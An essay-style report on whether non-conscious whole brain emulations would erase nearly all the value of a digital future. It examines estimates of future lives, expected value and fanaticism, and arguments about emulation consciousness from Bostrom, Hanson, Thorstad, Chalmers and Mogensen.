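# Would Digital Emulations Without Moral Value Erase Nearly All the Value of a Digital Future?

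## The scenario and the assumptions behind it

Whole brain emulation would involve scanning a person's brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a computer model that thinks and acts as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Some writers on the long-term future expect that, if it ever works, most of humanity's descendants will be emulations, because computers can run almost anywhere in space and can hold far more lives than planets can.

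Suppose a few volunteers upload themselves. Technicians scan their brains, and the volunteers hope to carry on as the resulting emulations. The emulations remember their childhoods, keep their friends and say they feel fine, so other people follow. After some generations nearly everyone lives on a computer, and the emulations spread from star to star, building more computers and filling them with more emulations, who report happy lives. But suppose none of the emulations feels anything. On a common view of what makes a life matter, their galaxy then contains about as much value as a galaxy of bare rock. The happy reports would give nobody a reason to suspect this, since a good copy of a person who says "I'm conscious" will say the same whether or not it has any experience.

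Whether this is a real danger or a confusion depends on claims about minds, ethics and how history is likely to go, and people who agree on one of these often disagree on another.

### The terms

Here, "emulation" means a model that reproduces the working of a particular brain. A program that imitates someone's letters is not an emulation, because it copies the person's output but not the brain processes that produced it.

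Emulations can differ in fidelity, the level of physical detail at which they copy the brain. The coarsest treat each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the sum is high enough, while the finest track individual molecules. Two emulations of the same brain at different fidelities might give nearly the same answers in conversation but differ greatly inside. So the question "would an emulation be conscious?" is incomplete unless it specifies the fidelity.

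To be conscious is to have experiences, so that there is something it is like to be you. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on Cold Takes, illustrates this with a detailed digital copy of you that lives in a virtual body and puts its hand on a virtual stove. The copy receives the signals that correspond to a burn, processes them, and sends out signals that jerk the hand away and make the mouth cry "Ow!" An engineer could check every step of this signal processing. The question about consciousness is whether the copy also feels pain.

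Moral value is the worth that a being's life or welfare has for its own sake, rather than for its usefulness to others. Many people think that only a conscious being can have it, or more exactly that nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no experiences. This report calls that view the experience requirement. The philosopher David Chalmers tests the intuition with a variant of the trolley problem, which a contributor to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics recounts. A runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless the driver steers it into five beings that behave just like humans but have no conscious experience. Chalmers reports that most people would steer into the five. This is decent evidence of what people believe, but some philosophers reject the belief. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* lists several, including Shelly Kagan and Peter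 Carruthers, who base moral standing on desires or agency that need not involve consciousness.

In this report, the "digital route" means that humanity's descendants expand into space as emulations or other minds on computers, and the "biological route" means that living humans or their biological descendants expand instead. A "zombie emulation" behaves like a conscious person but has no experience.

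### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and careful version of the worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He asked what would happen if minds that can copy themselves kept competing with no authority to set limits, and described two ways it could end badly. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", minds hand over their functions to outside modules until nothing conscious is left. In the other scenario, beings who spend nearly all their time working outbreed those who stop to enjoy themselves.

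Ten years later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the extreme case in a passage that people have quoted ever since. He imagined a society of economic miracles, with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which no being is conscious or has welfare that counts. He called it "A Disneyland with no children." In an essay that appears on Slate Star Codex Abridged, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander read this as one step beyond his own worry that competition may squeeze out love, art and hobbies because they aren't the most productive uses of anyone's time. He thought Bostrom feared that consciousness itself may not be productive enough to survive competition.

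In that version, consciousness fades after the upload, whereas in the galaxy of happy reports it was never there. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor separates the two cases, using X for whatever people value in a mind. Some people fear that uploading destroys X immediately. Others fear that later optimisation removes it, perhaps through a million tiny trades. In each trade, someone gives up a millionth of the features they care about and doubles their amount of all the rest. Every trade looks worthwhile, but by the end none of those features are left. The blogger expects the first emulations to have X and worries more about its gradual loss through such trades.

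The timing of the loss affects what anyone could do about it. If the first emulations are conscious, they have experience, value it, and can object to losing it. If uploading itself removes experience, emulations never have any, and any objections or reassurances they give come only from the copied brain patterns. From here on, the scenario is that experience is lost at uploading.

The economist Robin Hanson described the digital future much more concretely in *The Age of Em* (2016), which Alexander summarizes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Hanson forecasts that sometime in the next century or so, people will scan brains at microscopic scale and simulate them neuron by neuron. These emulations, which he calls "ems", need no food. They can run faster or slower than a human brain, depending on the hardware, and anyone with enough spare hardware can copy them like files. Copying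 changes the economy because a company with a thousand openings for programmers can find one brilliant, hard-working programmer and make a thousand copies. Wages then fall to the cost of renting the computer an em runs on, and there are eventually trillions of ems, most of them copies of a few exceptional people.

Hanson said he was leaving the question "is it conscious?" to others and would study only the social consequences. His colleague Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), didn't accept that Hanson had set the question aside, because Hanson tells readers that the book is about the lives of their descendants and then devotes it to ems. Caplan takes "my descendants" to mean biological humans, and thinks almost everyone else does too. In a second, shorter Econlib post (2016), he argued that an author with no view on whether ems are conscious would have given about half the book to biological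 humans, and that Hanson gave them something like 2%.

Caplan is right that Hanson treats ems as people, but Hanson's forecasts hardly depend on it. Wages, cities and working hours depend on what ems do, and a zombie emulation by definition does the same things as a conscious one. Everything in the book could therefore come true whether the world had trillions of people in it or almost none.

Tom West, a reader of Caplan's first post, suggested that engineers might create ems without experience by keeping the intellect and removing the self-awareness, so that nobody would need to motivate or fear them. Hanson replied in the comments that we know of no "self-awareness" part of the brain that could be removed while leaving the rest working. West agreed, but doubted that anyone could emulate a whole brain without first learning far more about what its parts do. Neither considered the possibility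 that matters most here, which is that ems might lack experience even if nobody removes anything.

Hanson's ems live in dense cities, and he gives reasons to think they would be less likely than we are to travel long distances or go into space. The galactic scale of the scenario comes from other writers. Will Bradshaw, who brought Bostrom's passage to the Effective Altruism Forum in *How worried should I be about a childless Disneyland?* (2019), observed that most of the grand galactic futures he had seen involved a mainly or entirely non-biological civilisation. He thought the risk of an empty future was high unless people acted to prevent it. Derek Shiller's *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* (2022) describes a more specific mechanism, in which the public decides too early that some digital minds are conscious, and society then commits itself to a future whose intelligent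 population consists mostly of zombies. His digital minds include emulations but also artificial companions not copied from a brain, and it is much easier to make a case for doubting that the companions are conscious.

### Three bad paths

Some writers call such a future a "zombie universe" and distinguish three paths to it.

The first is malicious extinction, in which humans and digital minds come into conflict over space or resources and the digital minds win. Hanson thinks ems would probably leave human property alone because they would rely on the same laws and financial institutions. Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in a single human year, so even if each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40%. This calculation implies about a hundred em generations per human year. Caplan isn't worried about this, since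 he expects employers to copy only the docile.

In consensual extinction, everyone uploads by choice, as in the opening example, and no one has to intend any harm. A digital life might offer faster thought and freedom from disease and violence. If society already believes that digital people are conscious and gives them rights, uploading looks like an easy choice. Each person who uploads also appears satisfied afterward.

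The remaining path, tragic curtailment, leaves only a few humans alive, while the digital population takes up space in which many more could have lived. The surviving humans might live in luxury or serve the machines. Hanson's humans, most of whom retire comfortably on their investments, would be an example if ems felt nothing and the arrangement lasted. Whether this outcome counts as a catastrophe depends on how much weight one gives to lives that never begin.

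Zombie emulations needn't lead to any of these. They could do the dull and dangerous work for a large population of living people, who would then be better off than if nobody had ever invented emulation. Their lack of experience does harm only when they take the place of beings who would have had lives.

### What has to be true

For the loss to occur, five things must hold together.

1. Most of humanity's descendants are digital. If people take the biological route, zombie emulations remain a sideshow.
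2. Emulations at the fidelity people actually use have no experience. It isn't enough that some crude model would lack it, if the models in use are better than that. Equally, it's no comfort that a perfect model would feel something if everyone runs a cheaper one.
3. Moral value requires experience. Otherwise the emulations' projects and friendships might be worth something even though nobody feels them.
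4. Few biological people remain. This doesn't follow from the digital majority, because a civilisation could contain a thousand emulations for every human and still contain an enormous number of humans.
5. Nobody corrects the error in time. "In time" means before the last people able to restart a biological population are gone, or before the emulations have taken up the resources such a population would need.

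The size of the loss, given all five, is a further matter and depends on how one adds up the value of lives.

The five assumptions are connected. In the consensual extinction scenario, they depend largely on a single belief, that emulations are conscious. People upload because they believe this, which makes the population digital and shrinks the biological one, and the same belief leaves them little reason to check whether it is true. A society that doubted its emulations were conscious would probably keep a sizable biological population as a precaution. The belief could still be true, however, and if emulations do have experiences, the same history of mass uploading without second thoughts is a great success.

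### Zombies in principle and emulations in fact

The word "zombie" causes much confusion here. In philosophy, a zombie is strictly an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person that has no experience. A zombie emulation is much less exotic. It shares a person's behaviour, and perhaps the organisation of their brain, but it is made of chips and wiring.

Zombies in the strict sense are possible in principle if their description contains no hidden contradiction, even if the laws of nature rule them out. Whether they are possible in this sense is therefore a separate question from whether emulations would be conscious under the actual laws of nature.

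Chalmers answers yes to both. He holds that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts, so there could have been a world physically identical to ours in which nobody felt anything. But he also holds that in our world, laws of nature tie experience to how a system is organised. On this view, an emulation that copied a brain's organisation finely enough would be conscious. Chalmers has remarked that people find this combination puzzling in a dualist. He answers that whether consciousness is identical to its physical basis is a separate question from whether that basis is biological or functional.

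The philosopher Ned Block holds nearly the opposite view. As a physicalist, he thinks a complete physical duplicate of a conscious person must be conscious, so strict zombies are impossible. Yet he doubts that anything non-biological can have experiences. These positions are compatible because an emulation is far from a physical duplicate of a brain. Eric Schwitzgebel's book manuscript *AI and Consciousness* lists Block with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as emphasising a biological view of consciousness. An earlier draft of the manuscript includes him among the theorists who think conscious AI is a far-distant prospect, if it's possible at all.

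Whether zombies are coherent doesn't settle whether emulations would be conscious. Block accepts that zombies are incoherent but can still deny that a working emulation must be conscious. Chalmers thinks sufficiently faithful emulations would be conscious, even though he accepts that we can imagine zombies without contradiction.

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, not on what they are made of. They can legitimately reach the conclusion of the first argument. If consciousness is simply a matter of functional organisation, then anything with the right organisation is conscious, and a zombie with that organisation makes no sense. But the argument then depends on functionalism, which Block and others dispute.

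## The view that nearly all the value would be lost

The argument for a near-total loss starts from the total view, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in all the lives it contains. Given the experience requirement, a zombie emulation adds nothing to that sum, however long it runs or however happy it seems. By the best-known estimates, almost all the lives that humanity's descendants could ever live would be digital, so if the emulations were zombies, nearly all the value would be lost.

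Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), states the moral assumptions more exactly. The assumptions are that the lives of persons usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or on whether the person already exists. A good life around another star in three billion years therefore counts for as much as a similar life now. Bostrom offers this as a simplified version of one important family of moral theories and doesn't try to settle whether they are right. Under other theories the loss is smaller, in some cases much smaller.

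To show why the future should weigh so heavily, he borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only the second war would prevent all future human history. A galaxy of zombie emulations resembles the second war in this respect because, despite all the activity in it, nobody is living a life.

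Bostrom counts such a future as an existential catastrophe, one that either ends intelligent life from Earth too early or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. He classes it as "unconsummated realisation", in which humanity develops mature technology but gets only a small fraction of the value it could have had. His example closely resembles his Disneyland with no children.

### Counting the lives

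Bostrom's smallest estimate counts only biological people living on Earth. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion.

He estimates that biological people spread through the universe could live a total of 10³⁴ life-years, or 10³² century-long lives. He starts by estimating how many stars people could ever reach, which is limited because the universe's expansion is accelerating. He then assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years. That averages 10¹⁵ life-years per star, so his total implies roughly 10¹⁹ reachable stars.

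For emulations, Bostrom replaces the planets with computers. He uses the futurist Robert Bradbury's estimate that one star can power 10⁴² operations per second. If emulating a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, each star can run 10²⁵ emulations at once. Stars last five billion years on average, so the total across all the stars is about 10⁵⁴ life-years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. (Bostrom also gives this as 10⁷¹ operations, but his inputs imply about 10⁷⁸. The error doesn't affect the life-years.) He regards both cosmic figures as lower bounds.

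Nearly all of the gap between the two estimates comes from the number of minds around each star. A star surrounded by computers hosts 10²⁵ emulations, while the average star in the biological estimate hosts a million people, because 999 in every thousand stars host nobody. *Digital minds are most of what matters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why one might expect such a gap. Living things need a stable habitat, and making other planets habitable is slow and expensive, whereas a civilisation could turn the raw materials of space into computers almost directly.

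A year later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised both estimates. An Effective Altruism Forum entry edited by Pablo (2022) gives his range for the number of stars within reach as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, depending on how fast the probes travel. He now supposed that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, again with a billion people on it for a billion years. This gives about 10³⁵ biological lives. For the digital estimate, he imagined surrounding stars with Dyson spheres, systems of solar collectors that capture most of a star's output, to power computers working close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. *Superintelligence 8*, a post about one of the book's chapters, puts the total at no less than 10⁸⁵ operations, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ emulated lives. That is 10²⁷ operations per life. Bostrom asks readers to suppose that these emulations "live rich and happy lives",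 but someone worried about zombies would doubt that assumption.

These are estimates of how many lives there could be. An expected total also weights each possible future by its probability. In an example from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth, with at least ten billion lives per century, contributes 10¹⁴ expected lives by itself.

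Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, tries to estimate the expected number of future lives. He considers four scenarios, in which humanity stays on Earth or fills the Solar System, the Milky Way or the entire reachable universe. For each, he multiplies the duration in centuries by the number of lives the region could support per century. To account for digital people, he also estimates the fraction of resources that goes to them and how many more lives the same resources could support digitally. A simulation combines these estimates with a credence in each scenario, and readers can enter their own credences. His headline result is about 10³⁰ lives, more than a billion billion times the number of people who have ever lived.

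The headline figure of 10³⁰ is hard to reconcile with Newberry's own table. The Milky Way scenario contains about 10³⁶ biological lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of it would contribute 10³⁰ expected lives even if every other scenario were impossible. Newberry thinks it would be overconfident to believe that humanity will never leave the Solar System, and his largest digital scenario contains 10⁵⁴ lives. The figure therefore makes more sense as a cautious lower bound than as an average over the futures he describes.

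### What is left if emulations feel nothing

Let B be the number of biological lives, D the number of emulated lives, and w the worth of one emulated life relative to one biological life. Then

value = B + wD

If an emulated life is worth as much as a biological one, w is 1. If emulations are zombies and moral value requires experience, w is 0 and the second term disappears. Carl Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to be "super-beneficiaries", much better than humans at turning resources into well-being (summarized in Mathers and Arb, 2022, *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*). That would put w above 1. If emulations mostly suffered, w would be negative.

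Take D to be 10⁵⁸, and suppose everyone believes that w is 1. The future then looks as if it is worth at least 10⁵⁸ lives. If w is really 0, this is what remains:

| Biological population | B (lives) | Share of the apparent value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | None |
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴² |
| People on planets throughout the reachable universe | 10³⁵ | 10⁻²³ |

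Even the last row shows a near-total loss, although it favors the biological side by assuming that biological and digital populations could both expand fully without competing for stars. With Bostrom's 2013 figures, the last two shares are 10⁻³⁶ and 10⁻²⁰, which makes no practical difference.

A digital future could lose nearly all of its apparent value and still be far better than the biological alternative. Suppose emulations had only faint or fleeting experiences and w was one in a million. Then 99.9999% of the apparent value would be missing, but the remainder would be worth 10⁵² lives, or 10¹⁷ times as much as the full biological expansion. The digital future would be worse only if w were zero or extremely close to it.

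### How solid is the ratio?

Part of the factor of 10²³ between D and B reflects how few people Bostrom puts in space. Newberry notes that Bostrom allows each star system an average of one billion lives per century, which is far fewer than the Earth holds now. Newberry assumes that settlers build habitats in open space, where only the supply of sunlight limits their number. The Sun's total output is about two billion times what reaches the Earth, so if the Earth's share can support around ten billion people, the Solar System can support about 2 × 10¹⁹. Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, where he said that space settlements built as huge rotating cylinders, with people living on the inside, would add many orders of magnitude to his biological total.

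Replacing Bostrom's one billion with Newberry's 2 × 10¹⁹ multiplies the biological total by 2 × 10¹⁰ and cuts the gap from a factor of about 10²³ to about 10¹³. Neither author published this estimate, which only combines their figures. It also favours the biological side, because it assumes much better engineering for the biological settlers but leaves the digital estimate unadjusted. Bostrom thinks the true digital number is probably larger, since a patient civilisation could wait for the universe to cool and compute more efficiently. Even with the adjustment, a full biological expansion would preserve only about two parts in ten trillion of the apparent value.

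Newberry's digital estimates imply a much smaller gap. He assumes that a digital person needs about 20 watts, the same as a human brain, and that 1% of the available sunlight goes to running digital people. The Solar System can then hold about 10²³ of them, around 10⁴ times his biological figure. His Milky Way estimates differ by a factor of 10⁹, but the biological estimate looks like a mistake. He says he multiplied the Solar System figure by the number of stars in the galaxy, at least 10¹¹, which would give about 10³⁰ lives per century, but he reports 10²⁵. Correcting this brings the gap back to roughly 10⁴.

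The ratio the argument depends on might be 10²³ or 10⁴. Much of the disagreement is about how efficient computers will be. Bostrom assumes they can approach the limits of physics, while Newberry assumes they do no better than a brain. If conscious emulations needed very fine detail, each would take more computation to run, and the ratio would be even smaller. At 10⁴, a zombie future with a full biological expansion alongside it would still be missing 99.99% of its apparent value, but as we'll see, the smaller ratio matters a lot to anyone deciding which route to take.

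### Lives that were never possible and lives that were wasted

A loss is relative to something else that could have happened, and a zombie galaxy can be a loss relative to very different things.

Suppose no program on any computer could ever have experiences. Then the 10⁵⁸ conscious digital lives were never possible, so choosing the wrong kind of scan didn't waste them. The zombies displaced the biological expansion, which is worth 10³⁵ lives on Bostrom's figures and about 2 × 10⁴⁵ at Newberry's density. They might also have displaced conscious beings that were neither biological nor programs on computers. As *Digital minds are most of what matters* points out, a mind might need a particular physical makeup without needing carbon.

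If a more detailed emulation would have been conscious, but people settled for one that needed less computing, then the digital lives were available. The civilisation built its computers around the stars but ran emulations on them that weren't conscious, so it lost nearly all of the 10⁵⁸ lives. The loss is somewhat smaller than 10⁵⁸ because more detailed emulations would have needed more computing, so fewer could have been run.

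An observer couldn't tell these galaxies apart, and they contain the same amount of value, B. But the people who set out to fill them should have stayed biological if no computer can host experience, whereas if finer emulations would have been conscious, they should have devoted more resources to each emulation and accepted a smaller population.

In either case the loss accumulates slowly. Bostrom observes that a civilisation starting from one planet can't expand faster than light, so it would take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually have. He calls a delay of several million years "brief". By that standard, a million years of zombie emulations would lose almost none of the future's potential value if somebody then noticed and changed course.

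### Why the same numbers favour going digital

Whoever chooses between the routes won't know what w is. Let p be their credence that an emulated life is worth as much as a biological one, and suppose for simplicity that it is otherwise worth nothing. The digital route then has an expected value of p × D and the biological route has a value of B. The digital route comes out ahead whenever

p > B / D

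Bostrom's 2013 figures give a break-even credence of 10⁻²⁰. The figures in *Superintelligence* lower it to 10⁻²³, and assuming that people settle at Newberry's density raises it to about 10⁻¹³. On any of these numbers, someone who thought emulations had a one-in-a-billion chance of being conscious should still send out the computers.

*Digital minds are most of what matters* makes the same point about expected minds. It argues that even if you were pretty sure digital minds were impossible, roughly all the minds you should expect in the future would be digital, because there would be so many of them if you were wrong. The essay is a plea to take the welfare of such minds seriously and isn't about zombie emulations. But its argument can also be used against the fear of an empty galaxy. The larger a digital future could be, the more there is to lose if it's empty, but also the more reason there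 is to bet that it won't be.

This depends on the ratio being enormous. With Newberry's estimates for both sides, the break-even credence is about 10⁻⁴. A credence in conscious emulations below 10⁻¹³ would be strange, but a convinced defender of the biological view might sincerely hold one below 10⁻⁴, and then even expected value would favour staying biological. The comparison is also all or nothing, although a civilisation could divide the stars between biological people and emulations.

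The formula also bears on how to build emulations. Since the digital route is worth p × D, a level of detail that doubled the chance of experience would be worth having even if it nearly halved the number of emulations. With credences around 10% or 50%, p has a lot of room to rise. So a person who accepts the argument for going digital has an excellent reason to spend heavily on answering the question of consciousness before doing so.

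### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Suppose someone thinks there is exactly a one-in-a-billion chance that emulations would be conscious. She is then 99.9999999% confident that the digital route would create nothing of value, while she can be confident that the biological route would create 10³⁵ good lives. Expected value still favours the digital route by a factor of 10¹⁴, and many people will feel that this conclusion is badly wrong.

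Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for a willingness to let such remote chances decide what to do. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith for the opposing view. One natural way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Otherwise, a large enough imagined payoff can outweigh any evidence. Bostrom writes that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain, but he adds in a note that extremely small chances raise important unresolved issues, which he doesn't discuss.

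Defenders of expected value can reply that rejecting fanaticism has strange results too. Suppose you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a 99.9% chance of saving a billion. Most people would take the chance. Now suppose the offer is repeated, each time with a slightly lower probability and a million times as many lives. If every trade is an improvement, you should prefer a minute chance of saving an enormous number of people to the certainty you started with. To avoid this conclusion, you have to say either that at some step a slight drop in probability outweighs a million-fold increase in lives saved, or that a long series of improvements can fail to leave you better off, and both are hard to accept. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas discuss the problem in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

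A threshold also gives different answers depending on how one groups the possibilities. A one-in-a-billion risk of disaster may seem negligible for a single star system, but a civilisation that ignores it in each of 10²⁰ systems should expect about a hundred billion disasters.

A different reply is that nobody is justified in holding such low credences. Bostrom points out that when an analysis makes a catastrophe look extremely improbable, the chance that the analysis is flawed may easily be much greater than the probability it gives. This applies at least as well to arguments about minds. Someone may have what looks like a proof that no program could feel anything, but the chance of a mistake in the proof is surely higher than one in ten trillion.

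I find it hard to see how the objection to fanaticism helps someone whose credence in conscious emulations is 10%, since a 10% chance isn't tiny.

Only ordinary caution can still count against the digital route for such a person, who might prefer a sure 10³⁵ lives to a gamble on 10⁵⁸. Thorstad mentions philosophers who defend aversion to risk, and others who defend aversion to ambiguity, or dislike of gambles with unknown odds. The odds that an emulation is conscious are highly ambiguous.

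Someone who is 90% confident that emulations would be conscious still thinks there is a 10% chance that the digital route leads to a galaxy with no conscious beings, so the fear of zombies doesn't depend on remote chances either.

### Thorstad's criticism of the totals

Thorstad mainly objects to how people calculate these enormous totals. He grants the total view for the sake of argument and identifies three mistakes. He is criticizing the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value, so the implications for emulations are not obvious.

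One mistake is to lump together the risks of all future centuries. Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, even if humanity never leaves the Earth. That cut is larger than it sounds, because to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting another billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction to about two in a million per century. Many of the writers Thorstad criticises put the risk for this century alone at 15 to 20%.

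Another mistake is to ignore the other dangers a surviving civilisation would still face. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, so the expected number of future lives is about four times what one century can hold. Thorstad's recalculation on this basis lowers the biological total for the Milky Way from 10³⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵. Even with a risk of only 0.1% per century, the total is no more than 10²⁸.

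The remaining mistake is assuming that people will fill whatever space they have. Global fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to around 2.3, and most demographers expect the population to peak this century and then shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born. He also considers a very optimistic model in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. If settlers took a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to a star five light-years away, the expansion would be twenty times slower.

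A constant background risk shrinks both the biological and digital totals. If both kinds of civilisation last equally long, the ratio between the totals depends only on how many lives each supports per century, so a zombie future still loses about the same share of its value. But the absolute loss is much smaller, which weakens the case for prioritising this danger over more immediate problems.

Low birth rates, by contrast, affect only the biological side. Thorstad leaves digital lives out of his recalculated totals, partly because digital populations might grow very differently. He later suggests that digital minds programmed to value expansion may be far more likely than humans to reach a meaningful share of their maximum numbers. If he is right, B is tiny compared with D, and the credence needed to favour the digital route is even lower than Bostrom's figures imply. But for someone certain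 that no computer can host experience, the loss becomes much less than astronomical, because the zombies would have displaced the twenty or thirty billion people who would otherwise have been born, about three times as many as are alive today.

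## The view that a faithful emulation would be conscious

Anyone choosing between the digital and biological routes needs a value for p, the credence that an emulated life is worth as much as a biological one. Functionalists set p high, at least for emulations whose parts affect one another as the brain's parts do.

Many people find this incredible. Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle take over the roles of the neurons in a brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that this would create a mind. The philosopher John Searle said much the same about water pipes. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it seems just as bizarre for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), excerpted from a 2010 paper, he adds that nobody knows how either a computer or a brain could be conscious.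 He thinks we should assume by default that both can be, since we know of no difference in principle between them.

That weakens the objection but gives little reason to believe that computers can be conscious. Brains are the only things we know to have experiences, and a default assumption is easy to overturn. Chalmers's main argument is for a stronger conclusion.

### Copying an organisation

A description of a brain's functional organisation lists the brain's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside signals. Anything that fits the description has the same organisation. The description leaves out what the parts are made of, so silicon chips might fit it as well as neurons do.

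A description of a brain can be crude, dividing it into two halves, or detailed, dividing it into all its neurons. Chalmers asks for enough detail to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and thinks that a description at the level of neurons probably has it. He claims that any system with the same organisation as a conscious brain, at that level of detail and in the corresponding state, has exactly the same experiences. The state matters because a sleeping twin could have the same organisation as you without sharing your experiences.

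As with zombies, he means this as a claim about the laws of nature in our world, not about what could exist without contradiction.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose you are at a basketball game. You see bright red and yellow uniforms, hear the crowd roaring and have a throbbing headache. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip. The chip detects the electrical and chemical signals the neuron would have received, works out how the neuron would have responded, and sends that response to the neighbouring neurons. The rest of your brain carries on exactly as before.

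The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can communicate directly, without turning their messages into chemicals and back. The surgeon continues until no neurons are left. Your behaviour never changes, because at every stage the remaining neurons receive the signals they would have received anyway. The result, which Chalmers calls Robot, has a silicon brain and still cheers at the same game and complains of the same headache.

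If Robot feels nothing, the vivid experiences you had at the start must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

If your experiences disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take you from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing. A surgeon could connect that neuron and its chip to a switch and turn your whole experience on and off. It would also be arbitrary for the change to come at, for example, the 40 billionth neuron and not the one before. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers suggests replacing the crucial neuron in ten or more pieces. Either experience fades across the pieces, or it vanishes when a single piece is replaced, and that piece can be divided further. Eventually the loss of a whole conscious life might depend on a few molecules. Small causes have large effects in some physical systems, such as the weather, but Chalmers points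 out that the quantities in those systems still pass through the values in between, so a similar change in consciousness would be a case of fading.

Consider someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe. If experience fades, Joe might see pale pink where you saw bright red, hear the crowd as a distant rumble, and have only a twinge of headache. But he would still say everything you would have said, admiring the bright uniforms and complaining about the noise. He would also believe what he says, at least if having a belief is a matter of how your brain works. So he would be alert and rational but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

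People's experiences do fade in ordinary life, for instance when they fall asleep, but then their abilities fade too. A drowsy person doesn't normally go on making fine judgements about colour while believing they are wide awake. Chalmers knows of no case in which a conscious person whose mind is working properly is so mistaken about their own experience. He concludes that Joe's experience probably hasn't faded and that Robot is as conscious as you were.

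Searle imagined the process differently. As the chips go in, you realise with horror that you are going blind. You try to tell the doctors, but you hear your own voice calmly saying that you see a red object. In this version you aren't mistaken about your experience, because you know it is disappearing. But your horror would have to occur somewhere. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when you were enjoying the game, and Searle presumably doesn't think the chips are horrified. So you could feel the horror only if thoughts can exist independently of everything in the brain.

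*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) uses a similar case against the view that experience has no effects. If a computer circuit that can't be conscious replaced a region of someone's brain, some experiences might vanish while the brain went on working as before. According to the paper, this is seemingly contradictory, because people normally know whether they based a decision on something they consciously experienced or on a gut feeling. That premise is close to Chalmers's assumption that people can tell what they are experiencing, so it gives his assumption little independent support.

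### Could Joe be wrong about his experience?

Some people are badly wrong about their experience. In Anton syndrome, damage to the brain's visual areas leaves patients blind, but they insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is not, because his brain has the same organisation as yours.

Block doesn't think Joe is in perfect order. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's objection that the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are failing completely, which sounds like a malfunction. Chalmers can deny this only by assuming that a mind is working properly as long as its organisation is intact, but whether organisation is all that matters is what is in dispute.

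The evidence that healthy people know what they are experiencing also comes entirely from people without chips in their heads. Someone who doubts that chips can support experience has an obvious reason to doubt that this evidence applies to Joe. If you suspected that a new type of camera recorded no colour, the reliability of older cameras wouldn't reassure you.

This is a good objection, but anyone who accepts it has to say that a person could lose most of their inner life, keep all their intelligence, and never suspect it. Mogensen himself finds Joe's case intuitively bizarre and wouldn't be surprised if somebody closed the gap that Block found.

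People sometimes give a weaker version of the argument. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which defends a non-physicalist view of the mind, describes its opponents as arguing that replacing one neuron is a negligible change, so consciousness stays the same, and that repeating the step eventually gives a conscious silicon brain. By that reasoning, a heap of sand remains a heap when only one grain is left. Chalmers's argument avoids this flaw because he allows that consciousness might fade by tiny steps. He objects instead to what people would be like partway through the replacement.

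### A middle with no faded experience

Mogensen offers a way to reject the conclusion without accepting that anyone's experience fades. Suppose consciousness is a type of brain activity, in the way water is H₂O. It is vague how much of a brain can be silicon before it stops being a brain, just as it is vague how many hairs a man can lose before he is bald. For someone in the middle of the process, there may be no definite answer to whether the activity in their head is brain activity. If so, there is also none to whether they are having your original, vivid experience. But they definitely aren't having any other experience, so they aren't having a dim one.

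On this account, as chips replace more of the neurons, it becomes less and less true that the vivid experience is there. Nobody sees pale pink and calls it red, and no single neuron's replacement definitely ends consciousness.

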